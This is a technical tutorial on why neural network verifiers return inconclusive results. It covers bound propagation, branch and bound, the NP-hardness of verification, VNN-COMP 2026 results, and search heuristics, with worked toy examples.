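# When Neural Network Verifiers Do Not Finish: Causes, Remedies and How to Report Inconclusive Results

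## What a verifier checks and which answers it can return

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given set, or to find an input that breaks the rule. The program that does this is called a verifier. Testing runs the network only on chosen inputs, so a clean result does not rule out violations on the others. To confirm that the rule holds, a verifier must prove that no violating input exists, and Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) stress in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that this is more than failing to find one.

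The first attempts, around 2001, handled networks with a single hidden layer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) then proved properties of aircraft-control networks with 300 neurons each, an order of magnitude larger than earlier tools had managed. Today's tools run on image classifiers with millions of parameters, but many of their runs still end without a proof or a counterexample. To interpret such a result, a reader needs to know what input the tool received, how it works towards an answer and which answers it can return.

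### Network, property and instance

A verifier treats a network as a fixed function whose weights training has already set. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant and applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive, in which case it returns the input unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, in which case it returns zero. Once we fix which neurons are active, the whole network becomes a linear function, which is easy to reason about. Verification is difficult because there are so many possible combinations of active and inactive neurons.

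A property consists of an input set C and a condition P on the outputs. For a network f, the verifier tries to prove that P(f(x)) is true for every x in C.

The first example is a property of image classifiers called local robustness. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, gives the network 3,072 numbers. The input set contains every picture whose numbers each lie within a distance ε of the original's, and the condition requires the correct class to score higher than every other class. With ε = 1/255, each number may move by one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, a change the eye does not notice. Even counting only pictures that an ordinary image file can store, three choices for each of 3,072 numbers make more than 10^1465 pictures, which is too many to test. A proof covers them all, but each original photograph needs its own proof.

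The second example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose 45 prototype networks Katz and colleagues verified. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Property 6 says that if the intruder is sufficiently far away, the network must advise "clear of conflict". MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* gives the exact conditions. The distance is between 12,000 and 62,000 feet, the intruder is at least 0.7 radians (40 degrees) off the aircraft's nose on either side, and its heading is within 0.005 radians (0.3 degrees) of the exact opposite of the aircraft's own. The property also applies to only one of the 45 networks. Because these numbers define the property,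 a proof of it does not show what the network advises when a distant intruder flies a crossing course, although the English sentence seems to cover that case. Anyone who relies on a proof should therefore read the numerical conditions as well as the English description.

An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and people run verifiers and count results by instance. For example, NeVerTools' *Command-line interface* documents a command that takes a network file and a property file and has an option for the timeout.

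The network file is usually in ONNX, a common format that stores a network's operations and weights, so a verifier can read the same file that runs in deployment. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that ONNX does not formally define what its operations compute.

The property file is in VNN-LIB, a text format that names the network's inputs and outputs and lists constraints on them. The first version's syntax was loose enough for tools to adopt incompatible variants. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a successor with a formal grammar and a defined meaning for each query.

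Both formats are standard in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on the same instances and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for thirteen tools, with 3,373 instances in the main track.

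### A network small enough to work by hand

Consider a network with one input and two ReLU neurons whose outputs it adds:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The task is to prove that f(x) ≤ 1.5 for every x in [−1, 1]. A person can quickly see that f(x) = |x|, so its maximum on this range is 1 and the property holds with a margin of 0.5. A verifier must use a procedure that also works for networks with thousands of neurons, where the answer can't be found by inspection.

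The procedure that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic. It is the simplest form of bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. The input x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x. A ReLU turns the range [−1, 1] into [0, 1]. The sum of two numbers in [0, 1] lies in [0, 2], so the procedure yields f(x) ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove a limit of 1.5.

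*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) uses a margin, here 1.5 − f(x), which must not be negative. If the lower bound on the margin is zero or more, the property holds. If the upper bound is below zero, every input in the range is a counterexample. Here the bounds are −0.5 and 1.5, so the result is inconclusive because zero lies between them. A tool that had only interval arithmetic would stop and print "unknown".

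The bound is loose because interval arithmetic does not track that both neurons depend on the same x. For f to reach 2, the first neuron would need x = 1 while the second needed x = −1. The looseness comes from unstable neurons, which the computed bounds allow to be either active or inactive. Both neurons are unstable on [−1, 1]. On a narrower interval such as [0.2, 1], neither is unstable, and interval arithmetic gives the exact range of f.

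One remedy is to cut the range at x = 0 and bound each half separately. On [−1, 0] the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so f(x) ≤ 1. On [0, 1] the roles are reversed, so f(x) ≤ 1 again. Both bounds are below 1.5 and the halves cover the whole range, so the property holds. This method is called branch and bound. It splits an undecided problem into smaller cases, bounds each one, discards those it has proven and splits the rest again. Here, the cut at 0 divides the input range and also fixes whether each neuron is active. In larger networks, dividing the input range and fixing neurons as active or inactive are two different ways to split, and tools choose between them.

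The other remedy is a better bound. A relaxation encloses the network's true behaviour in something simpler, in this case straight lines. If an unstable neuron's input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), the line through the two end points of the ReLU's graph runs above the graph everywhere between them:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1 the bound for the first neuron is (x + 1)/2 and for the second (1 − x)/2. In the sum the x cancels:

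f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The linear bounds therefore prove the property without a split. They keep x as a symbol, so they retain the dependence that the intervals lose. They are still not exact, since at x = 0 they allow f to be 1 when it is 0. This example is favorable because the line touches the graph where f is largest. Bunel and colleagues use a similar two-input network as their running example, −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−2, 2], and try to prove that the output stays above −5. Interval arithmetic fails there because it again loses the dependence, giving a lower bound of −8 when the true minimum is −4.

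If the limit is 0.9 instead of 1.5, the property is false. One evaluation is enough to show this, since the network outputs 1 at x = 1, so that input is a counterexample. An upper bound of 1 would not have been enough, because a loose upper bound can exceed the limit even when the property is true.

| Step | Result | Limit 1.5 | Limit 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds on [−1, 1] | f(x) ≤ 2 | unknown | unknown |
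| Interval bounds after a split at 0 | f(x) ≤ 1 on each half | holds | undecided, more splits needed |
| Linear upper bounds on [−1, 1] | f(x) ≤ 1 | holds | unknown |
| Running the network at x = 1 | f(1) = 1 | undecided | violated |

Branch and bound with intervals alone would also refute the limit of 0.9, but slowly. It has to halve [−1, 1] five times, down to [0.9375, 1], before it reaches a piece on which every input breaks the rule. Many verifiers therefore begin with an attack, a quick search for a counterexample that usually follows the network's gradient, and compute bounds only if the attack finds none.

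### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports "holds" for a false property. It is complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it would decide every instance of the class it accepts. Boetius and colleagues also require a sound tool's counterexamples to be genuine.

Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete. In the example, its bound of 2 was correct but too loose to be useful. Boetius and colleagues cite interval arithmetic combined with repeated halving of the input range as complete, because the bounds tighten as the pieces shrink. Properties whose true maximum is exactly at the limit can be an exception. Attacks, by contrast, can refute a property but cannot prove one. Bunel and colleagues call such methods "unsound", but the word's meaning can differ between papers.

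SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, is unsound in the sense used here. It estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and optimisation, and reports a proof when the estimated range excludes a violation. Since samples can miss the extremes, its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". A "holds" from SobolBox is a different kind of evidence from one based on guaranteed bounds, even if the two look the same in a results file.

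Ladner and colleagues report ACAS Xu results that show the practical benefit of completeness. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack, then computes linear bounds, and then stops, decided 92 of the 186 instances. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, adds branch and bound to linear bounds and decided all 186.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to answer in finite time, but completeness doesn't limit how long that takes. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive neurons. Katz and colleagues, who also proved the verification problem NP-complete, note that a naive search may have to check every combination. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10^90 cases. A tool that settled a million cases per second could check all the combinations for only 26 neurons in the 116 seconds that VNN-COMP allows for an ACAS Xu instance. Real tools do far better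 because one good bound can settle a huge number of cases at once, but the bounds are not guaranteed to be good enough on a particular instance. When they aren't, a complete tool reaches its time limit before finishing the search, and the user learns no more than they would from an incomplete tool.

Even the best verifiers sometimes run out of time. Ladner and colleagues include an experiment in which α,β-CROWN, set up for complete verification, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness instances on six image classifiers. It timed out on 2,994 instances overall, and on 14.33% of the instances for one of the classifiers.

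### Why a proof prints as "unsat"

Many tools print "unsat" when they have proved a property and "sat" when they have refuted it, and newcomers tend to confuse the two. The words come from satisfiability solvers, programs that look for values that make a formula true. SAT Competition's *Output Format* allows a solver to print "UNSATISFIABLE" only if it has a proof that no such values exist, and requires "UNKNOWN" whenever the solver can determine nothing about the formula.

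Verifiers took over the convention by turning the question around. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample: an input inside the allowed set whose output breaks the rule. In version 2.0, and leaving out the line that states the version, the toy problem reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
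```

The first two assertions give the input set. The third negates the property by requiring an output above 1.5. No x satisfies all three, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. Replacing 1.5 with 0.9 in the last line makes the query satisfiable, and the tool should then return "sat" with x = 1. For the photograph, the negated property is a list of alternatives, one for each wrong class that might score as high as the right one.

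A common mistake is to write the rule itself instead of its negation. If the last line said that Y is at most 1.5, the tool would print "sat" and return some harmless input such as x = 0, and a reader would record a violation even though the property holds. Running the network on the returned input exposes the mistake.

Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, while many verifiers reason about exact real numbers. Roy and colleagues made the word "real" in the declarations an explicit permission for the verifier to do so, with the acknowledgement that its answer may not hold for the network as it executes. Declaring "float32" does not give this permission.

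### The possible outcomes

Every run ends in one of six ways. Two are conclusive and the other four are inconclusive.

| Outcome | What happened | What the user learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds ("unsat", "verified") | The tool ruled out a counterexample on the whole input set | If the tool is sound, no input in the set breaks the rule | Inputs outside the set, other networks, errors in the tool or from rounding |
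| Violated ("sat") | The tool found an input that breaks the rule | The network fails on this input, and anyone can rerun it | How many such inputs there are and whether they occur in use |
| Unknown | The tool stopped by itself | This method, with these settings, could not decide the instance | Whether the property is true |
| Timeout | The run reached its limit | The limit was too short for this tool on this machine | Whether the property is true, and how much longer the run needed |
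| Out of memory | The run needed more memory than the machine had | The instance was too large for this tool on this machine | Whether the property is true, and whether more memory would have been enough |
| Error | The tool crashed or could not process the files | Something is wrong with the tool, the files or the installation | Whether the property is true, and often whether the analysis began at all |

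Of the two conclusive answers, a counterexample is easier for a user to check, because anyone with the network can run it on that input. A "holds" answer comes with no similar test, so how far a user can trust it depends on the tool.

The labels for inconclusive outcomes are less consistent than the table suggests. "Unknown" usually means that the bounds were too loose, as with the interval bound of 2. But SobolBox also prints "unknown", without examining the property, for any network with more than 21,201 effective inputs, the most that its sampling method can handle. "Timeout" does not always mean that a time limit was reached. A MathWorks example checked ACAS Xu property 2 on all 45 networks and printed "verified" for 4, "violated" for 39 and "timeout" for 2. Its search stops after a preset number of splitting rounds, 150 by default, so a faster computer would have reached the same "timeout"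 results sooner.

Those two instances also show that a timeout gives little information about the network. The competition's ACAS Xu benchmark includes property 2 on all 45 networks, and in 2026 three tools decided every instance in it, including the two on which this tool timed out.

When a verifier returns an inconclusive result, its failure to find a counterexample is only as informative as its search was thorough. SoundnessBench, a VNN-COMP benchmark, contains properties with deliberately planted counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples on 45 of the benchmark's 60 instances, while SuperSimple, which can refute a property only with a standard gradient attack, found none.

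## Why the search outgrows the time limit

A complete verifier that reaches its time limit has usually spent the run on branch and bound. The search takes roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time per case. The time per case rises with the size of the network, and Bunel and colleagues point out that this alone can become a bottleneck for tools that solve a linear program (an optimisation problem with only linear terms) in every case. The number of cases is usually the bigger problem, because it can double with each unstable neuron.

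### The worst case

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For verification, the solution is a counterexample, which a single run of the network can check. Verification is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

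Translating a known NP-complete problem, usually 3-SAT, into a network is enough to show that verification is this hard. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true.

The VNN-COMP benchmark SAT ReLU contains such translations. According to Ladner and colleagues, a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLU neurons and two outputs. The construction below has the same size and shows why the translation works.

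Each input xᵢ lies between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause gets one neuron. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" the neuron is

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

If every input is exactly 0 or 1, this neuron returns 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons' outputs, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true.

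Fractional inputs would spoil this. With every input at 0.5, every clause neuron returns 0, whether or not the formula has a solution. The network therefore has two more neurons for each variable, which it combines as

ReLU(xᵢ) − 2 · ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5)

This expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, is its sum over all the variables, so y₂ ≤ 0 only if every input is 0 or 1.

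The verifier then has to find an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, or prove that there is none. These inputs are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

This result concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no method is fast on all networks, but the result does not show how common the slow ones are or whether a particular trained network is among them. Even on the SAT ReLU benchmark, whose 100 formulas have up to 100 variables and therefore up to 2^100 possible assignments, four tools decided every instance with about 100 seconds for each. A timeout is therefore weak evidence that an instance is intractable, since another tool may finish it quickly.

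The same benchmark shows that proofs are harder to complete than refutations. A proof has to cover every case, whereas a search for a counterexample can stop at the first one it finds. Two of the competing tools, NNV and n2v, found a counterexample for all 50 formulas that have a solution but completed none of the proofs for the 50 that have no solution.

The number of cases is finite only for piecewise linear networks, such as those built from ReLUs. Outside this class, there are verification problems that no algorithm can decide, however long it runs.

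### How fast the cases multiply

A network with 40 unstable neurons has up to 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) combinations of active and inactive neurons. A tool that settled 100,000 cases a second would need 127 days to check them all. With 50 unstable neurons, it would need 357 years. Raising the time limit from 100 to 1,000 seconds allows for only three more unstable neurons.

Real searches are much smaller than this, for two reasons. First, many combinations never occur. In a single layer of 50 neurons with five inputs, each neuron switches along a flat boundary. Fifty such boundaries can divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, so at most that many of the 2^50 combinations can occur. Second, one bound can prove the property for many combinations at once. If a tool has fixed 10 of 40 neurons and its bound proves the property for that case, it can skip the 2^30 combinations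 of the other 30.

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input range instead of the neurons. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so halving each input's range three times gives 8^5 = 32,768 small boxes. Bounds on a small box are tight because few neurons remain unstable there. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range just once would give 2^3072 boxes, a number with 925 digits. Halving only a few ranges achieves little, because after 30 halvings along any branch, at least 3,042 inputs still have their full range.

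Bunel and colleagues found that methods for choosing which input to split worked well on small problems, but were either too slow with many inputs or ineffective on convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. Verifiers therefore normally split neurons when checking image classifiers. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

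### What makes an instance hard in practice

Since one good bound can remove most of the tree, the quality of the bounds largely decides how long a search takes. The straight-line relaxation was exact for the toy network in the first section, but a small change is enough to make it fail. Consider a network with two inputs, both in [−1, 1]:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Its true maximum is 2. The input of each neuron ranges from −2 to 2, so the straight-line bound for each is ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the two gives

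g ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The bound is too high by 1. For example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, it allows each neuron to output 1.5, although both output 1.

Better optimisation cannot fix this, because the straight line is already the lowest linear upper bound on a single ReLU over that range. Any method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex shape will therefore give a bound of 3 or more. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) called this limit a "convex relaxation barrier". They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best relaxation of this kind exactly on a range of image classifiers, and this closed little of the gap left by faster versions.

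To get below the barrier, a verifier must either consider several neurons together or split into cases by whether a neuron is active. Suppose it splits, and the limit to prove is 2.5. If the first neuron is inactive, the bound drops to 2, which proves that case. If the first neuron is active, the bound stays at 3, so the verifier must also split on the second neuron. Both of the resulting cases have a bound of 2, so the proof ends with three cases.

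A network that adds up the outputs of 20 copies of this one, each with its own two inputs, has 40 unstable neurons, a true maximum of 40 and a first bound of 60. Each copy the search fully splits lowers the bound by 1 and triples the number of cases. The number of copies it must split depends on the margin, which is the distance between the true maximum and the limit.

| Limit to prove | Margin | Copies to split | Final cases | Time at 100,000 cases a second |
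|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 1 | immediate |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 59,049 | 0.6 seconds |
| 45 | 5 | 15 | 14,348,907 | 2.4 minutes |
| 40.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 9.7 hours |

Every row has the same network, input set and number of unstable neurons. Only the limit in the property changes, yet the time goes from immediate to 9.7 hours. Even on the same network, a property that is only just true can be much harder to prove than one that holds by a wide margin.

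The example is artificial in that its copies are independent, and a person would notice this and bound each one separately. A verifier could also add the joint constraint that the two neurons of a pair sum to at most x₁ + 1, which holds on the whole input range and gives the exact maximum of 40 without any split. The long search therefore results from the method as well as the network, and a different method may avoid it.

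The size of the input set also affects how long the search takes. A larger set widens the range of values each neuron can take, so more neurons become unstable and each relaxation becomes looser. Bunel and colleagues tested the same image networks at different values of ε, the largest permitted change to an input, and found that difficulty depended on both ε and network size. Difficulty does not necessarily increase with ε. At a very small ε, the first bound may be enough to prove the property, and at a large ε, an attack may find a counterexample at once. The slow runs tend to lie in between, where the property is close to changing from true to false.

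Bounds get looser with depth because each layer's bounds are calculated from those of the layer before it. If each layer widened the ranges by an extra 20%, they would be about 22 times too wide after 17 layers. Real networks do not follow such a simple rule, but this compounding explains why a method that gives tight bounds after two layers may give useless ones after twenty.

ReluSplitter, a tool that Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen published in 2025, shows that these difficulties do not depend on what the network computes. It takes an instance and rewrites the network so that some stable neurons become unstable, without changing the network's output for any input. Whether the property holds therefore stays the same, but the property becomes harder to verify.

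A simple identity shows how this is possible. Suppose that a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always active and returns z, so the verifier can treat it as linear. The same value can also be written with two neurons:

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

Both new neurons are unstable, since z − 2 lies between −1 and 1. At z = 2, the straight-line bounds allow the expression to take any value from 1.5 to 2.5, whereas the original neuron gave exactly 2. A verifier that cannot detect that the two forms are equivalent starts with a looser bound and has two more neurons to split.

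VNN-COMP 2026 included 120 instances from ReluSplitter, based on older benchmarks such as ACAS Xu. The two highest-placed tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, decided all of them. PyRAT decided 94, although it decided every instance of the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark. These totals do not measure how much harder ReluSplitter's rewriting made the problems, because they combine original and rewritten networks and include instances based on benchmarks other than ACAS Xu.

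### What shrinks the search tree

Developers have reduced the number of cases mainly by choosing better places to split, adding constraints that tighten the bounds, and examining the open cases in a better order.

The choice of split matters most near the top of the tree, because every case below inherits it. If the first split does not help, both halves are almost as hard as the original problem and the tool does the same work twice. On networks with few inputs, the tool splits by halving the range of one input. Earlier tools chose the input for which the range times a bound on the network's gradient was largest. Rubies-Royo et al. (2019) argue in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* that this gradient bound is often loose and that the error comes from the relaxed neurons. They calculate how much the neurons' bounds would tighten if one side of the input box shrank, using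 quantities that a linear-program solver already produces. On ACAS Xu, this considerably reduced the number of boxes.

On networks with many inputs, the verifier must choose which neuron to fix. Most tools rank the neurons with a quick estimate. A common refinement, filtered smart branching, uses such an estimate to make a shortlist, then tries one split on each candidate and compares the resulting bounds. The method in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries two successive splits for each candidate, but only near the top of the tree, and then returns to the faster rule.

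In Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors, they score a trial split by the number of other neurons that it makes stable. If it settles a neurons in one half and b in the other, the score is

a × b / (a + b + 1)

A split that settles nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split that settles five in each scores 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because a lopsided split leaves one half nearly as hard as before. The trial can also show that a neuron is active in both halves, which means it is active in the whole case and the tool never needs to split on it.

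Davis and colleagues compared the method with the rules that each tool already used. BaBSR and pseudo-impact are two such rules in Marabou.

| Verifier, previous rule and benchmark | Instances | Decided with the previous rule | Decided with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, BaBSR, properties based on activation patterns | 235 | 30 | 47 |
| Marabou, BaBSR, networks from computer systems | 120 | 80 | 80 |
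| Marabou, pseudo-impact, networks from computer systems | 120 | 82 | 94 |
| Marabou, pseudo-impact, digit classifiers with four layers of 256 neurons | 500 | 298 | 295 |
| α,β-CROWN, filtered smart branching, six image classifiers | 1,072 | 617 | 619 |

Lookahead helped much more where the existing rule chose badly than where it already chose well. In α,β-CROWN, it made the search 15% to 24% faster on average for the proofs that needed splitting, but only two more instances were decided and 453 remained open. Such a small effect is expected when the work grows exponentially. If each additional neuron doubles the work, a 20% time saving offsets about a third of a neuron.

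The trials also take time. With lookahead on, Marabou's solving time rose from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds on one easy instance, including 2.17 seconds of lookahead, but fell from 538 to 66 seconds on a hard one, including 7 seconds of lookahead. A user whose instances mostly finish in under a second therefore has little reason to turn lookahead on.

The second approach adds cutting planes, or cuts, which are linear inequalities that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some impossible behaviours in the relaxation violate. Adding a cut tightens the bound and keeps the verifier sound. The inequality that limited each pair of neurons to x₁ + 1 in the example above is a cut.

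Finding useful cuts automatically is difficult. An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, took them from a general-purpose solver for mixed integer programs, which are linear problems where some variables must be whole numbers. On large networks, the solver may not return any cuts before the time limit. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduces BICCOS, a method in α,β-CROWN that obtains cuts from the search itself.

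An ordinary search discards a case once it has proven it, and learns nothing from it for the rest of the tree. BICCOS turns the proven case into a constraint. Let zᵢ be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive, and suppose the tool has proven the property for all inputs on which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. No counterexample can then have both of them inactive, so the tool may add

z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1

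In the relaxation, z₁ and z₃ can take any value between 0 and 1, so this inequality can tighten the bounds in other branches before the search splits on either neuron.

A cut is stronger when it involves fewer neurons. A cut on two neurons excludes one of their four combinations of states, while a cut on 20 excludes one of about a million, which rarely helps. BICCOS therefore removes neurons from each proven case and keeps the shorter cut if the proof still works without them. It also builds several shallow trees before the main search to collect cuts. Zhou and colleagues report that it generates hundreds of useful cuts and consistently raises the number of instances decided, including on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks that were too large for the solver-based cuts.

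The third approach changes which open case the tool examines next but leaves the tree as it is. The simplest procedure takes cases in the order they arose. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABONN, a tool that instead starts with the cases that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. It scores each case by how far the bound on the margin lies below zero and how many neurons the search has already fixed. The number of fixed neurons matters because a negative bound is less likely to be a false alarm when little relaxation remains. ABONN combines this score with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that concentrates on promising branches but still samples the others.

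In a test with 552 problems, ABONN was up to 15.2 times faster than existing tools on MNIST digits and up to 24.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. Its successor, Oliva, was up to 25 times faster on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10 in a test with 690 problems. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of Oliva, one that always takes the most suspicious case and another that chooses more randomly at first so that a misleading score does not trap it in one part of the tree.

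These figures are the largest gains, not typical ones, and they come mainly from false properties. When a property is false, the right order can lead the tool to a counterexample after a few cases, so it can skip the rest of the tree. When the property is true, the tool must settle every case regardless of order. A better order can therefore help a user who suspects a violation, but a user who expects a proof needs tighter bounds or better splits.

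### ACAS Xu and the larger image networks

Results on the ACAS Xu benchmark show how much these improvements can achieve together. The benchmark applies four properties to all 45 networks and six more to one network each, for a total of 186 instances. In the first runs by Katz and colleagues and by their successors, times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each decided all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Each proved the property in 139 instances and found counterexamples in the other 47.

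Many runs ended well before the time limit. PyRAT needed between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 instances, all of which hold. NNV, another complete tool, finished all but one of the same instances, taking between 19 and 98 seconds on each.

Better algorithms only partly explain the three tools' success. All three ran on a machine with a graphics processor, which let them compute bounds for many cases at once. The benchmark has also been public for years, so developers have had time to tune their tools to it, and Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their aims for future competitions. On isomorphic ACAS Xu, a newer set of 50 instances based on ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN decided all 50, but PyRAT decided only 40 and Vibecheck 38.

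Some instances on the larger image networks remain unsolved. The table shows the best tool's result on these networks and on other benchmarks from the 2026 competition. Where a benchmark's instances have different time limits, the table gives the average limit.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit | Decided by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 6 | 275 | about 27 seconds | 80 of 80 |
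| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | about 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
| VGGNet-16 | up to 150,528 | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 178 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network nearly constant. The image generators are also large, but they have only five inputs. The drone controller has just 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck completed any of its 68 proofs. PyRAT and NNV could read the files and found some of the counterexamples, but they proved nothing within the time limit.

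The pictures in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks are harder than average because the team that proposed the benchmarks first removed those for which simple linear bounds were sufficient. The results therefore also do not show what share of ordinary pictures a verifier can handle. Another benchmark deliberately includes instances on which α,β-CROWN had earlier timed out after 1,000 seconds, and the best tool decided 38 of 60 instances there.

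One image benchmark appears to contradict this pattern. The tool ACT reported a proof for all 200 of its instances, which use two small vision transformers (networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches). α,β-CROWN came second with 123. ACT's proofs need independent confirmation before the benchmark can be considered solved, because ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition. The benchmark's designers also warn that it may fail to expose an unsound verifier, since they removed the instances for which their attack found a counterexample.

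## Runs that cannot end, and runs that stall

A run may reach its time limit for one of three reasons. The search may be finite but too long to complete in time, because of the exponential growth described in the last section. The procedure may be unable to finish on this instance, however long it runs. Or the program may have stalled, for example because one process is waiting for a message that will never arrive. The results file records "timeout" in all three cases, but a longer limit helps only in the first.

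### A true property that bisection never proves

Consider a network in which two separate neurons compute the same value and the output is their difference:

h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The output is 0 for every x. The task is to prove that h(x) ≤ 0 on [0, 1], which is true but leaves no margin.

Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as unrelated. On a box from a to b, each neuron outputs something between a and b, so the bounds allow a difference of up to b − a, the width of the box. This bound on the difference is 1 on the whole range, 0.5 on each half and 0.25 on each quarter. After n rounds of halving there are 2^n boxes, each with a bound of 2^−n. That is never zero, so the verifier cannot prove the property on any box. No counterexample exists either, so it keeps splitting.

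If the limit is 0.001 instead of 0, the same procedure finishes after ten rounds, with 1,024 boxes of width 0.00098. A limit of 0.000001 takes 20 rounds and about a million boxes.

The same reasoning applies to other networks. Suppose that on a box of width w the computed bound exceeds the true maximum by at most K × w, where K depends on the network. If the property holds with margin m, the verifier can prove it on every box narrower than m/K, so the search ends. If the property is false, some input exceeds the limit, and the bounds on a small enough box around that input will show it. Bisection can run forever only when the true maximum exactly equals the limit, which makes m zero.

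A computer cannot halve a box forever, because its numbers have limited resolution. But reaching that resolution across [0, 1] in double precision would require about 2^53 boxes, which would take about 2,850 years to process at 100,000 a second.

A different method proves the original property immediately. Both neurons are active on all of [0, 1], so a tool that tracks this replaces each with x and gets x − x = 0. Linear bounds give the same result because the x terms cancel.

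Linear bounds don't remove the problem in general, however. On the range [−1, 2], both neurons are unstable. For a box from l (negative) to u (positive), the straight-line relaxation allows h to be as large as

u|l| / (u + |l|)

This is positive for every box that has 0 in its interior. Halving [−1, 2] never produces a cut at exactly 0, because the cuts lie at −1 + 3k/2^n for whole numbers k, and 3k never equals 2^n. One box therefore always straddles 0, so the search never ends, even though it proves every other box. Splitting on the neurons instead takes at most four cases. The output is 0 in all of them: x − x if both neurons are active, 0 − 0 if both are inactive, and 0 if only one is active, because x must then be 0.

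Neuron splitting finishes because a ReLU network has finitely many combinations of active and inactive neurons and the search never revisits one it has settled. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) proves termination for the basic search in NeuralSAT, a verifier that also learns constraints from failed cases. The search still terminates if the tool restarts it and forgets some of those constraints, but the proof is more complicated.

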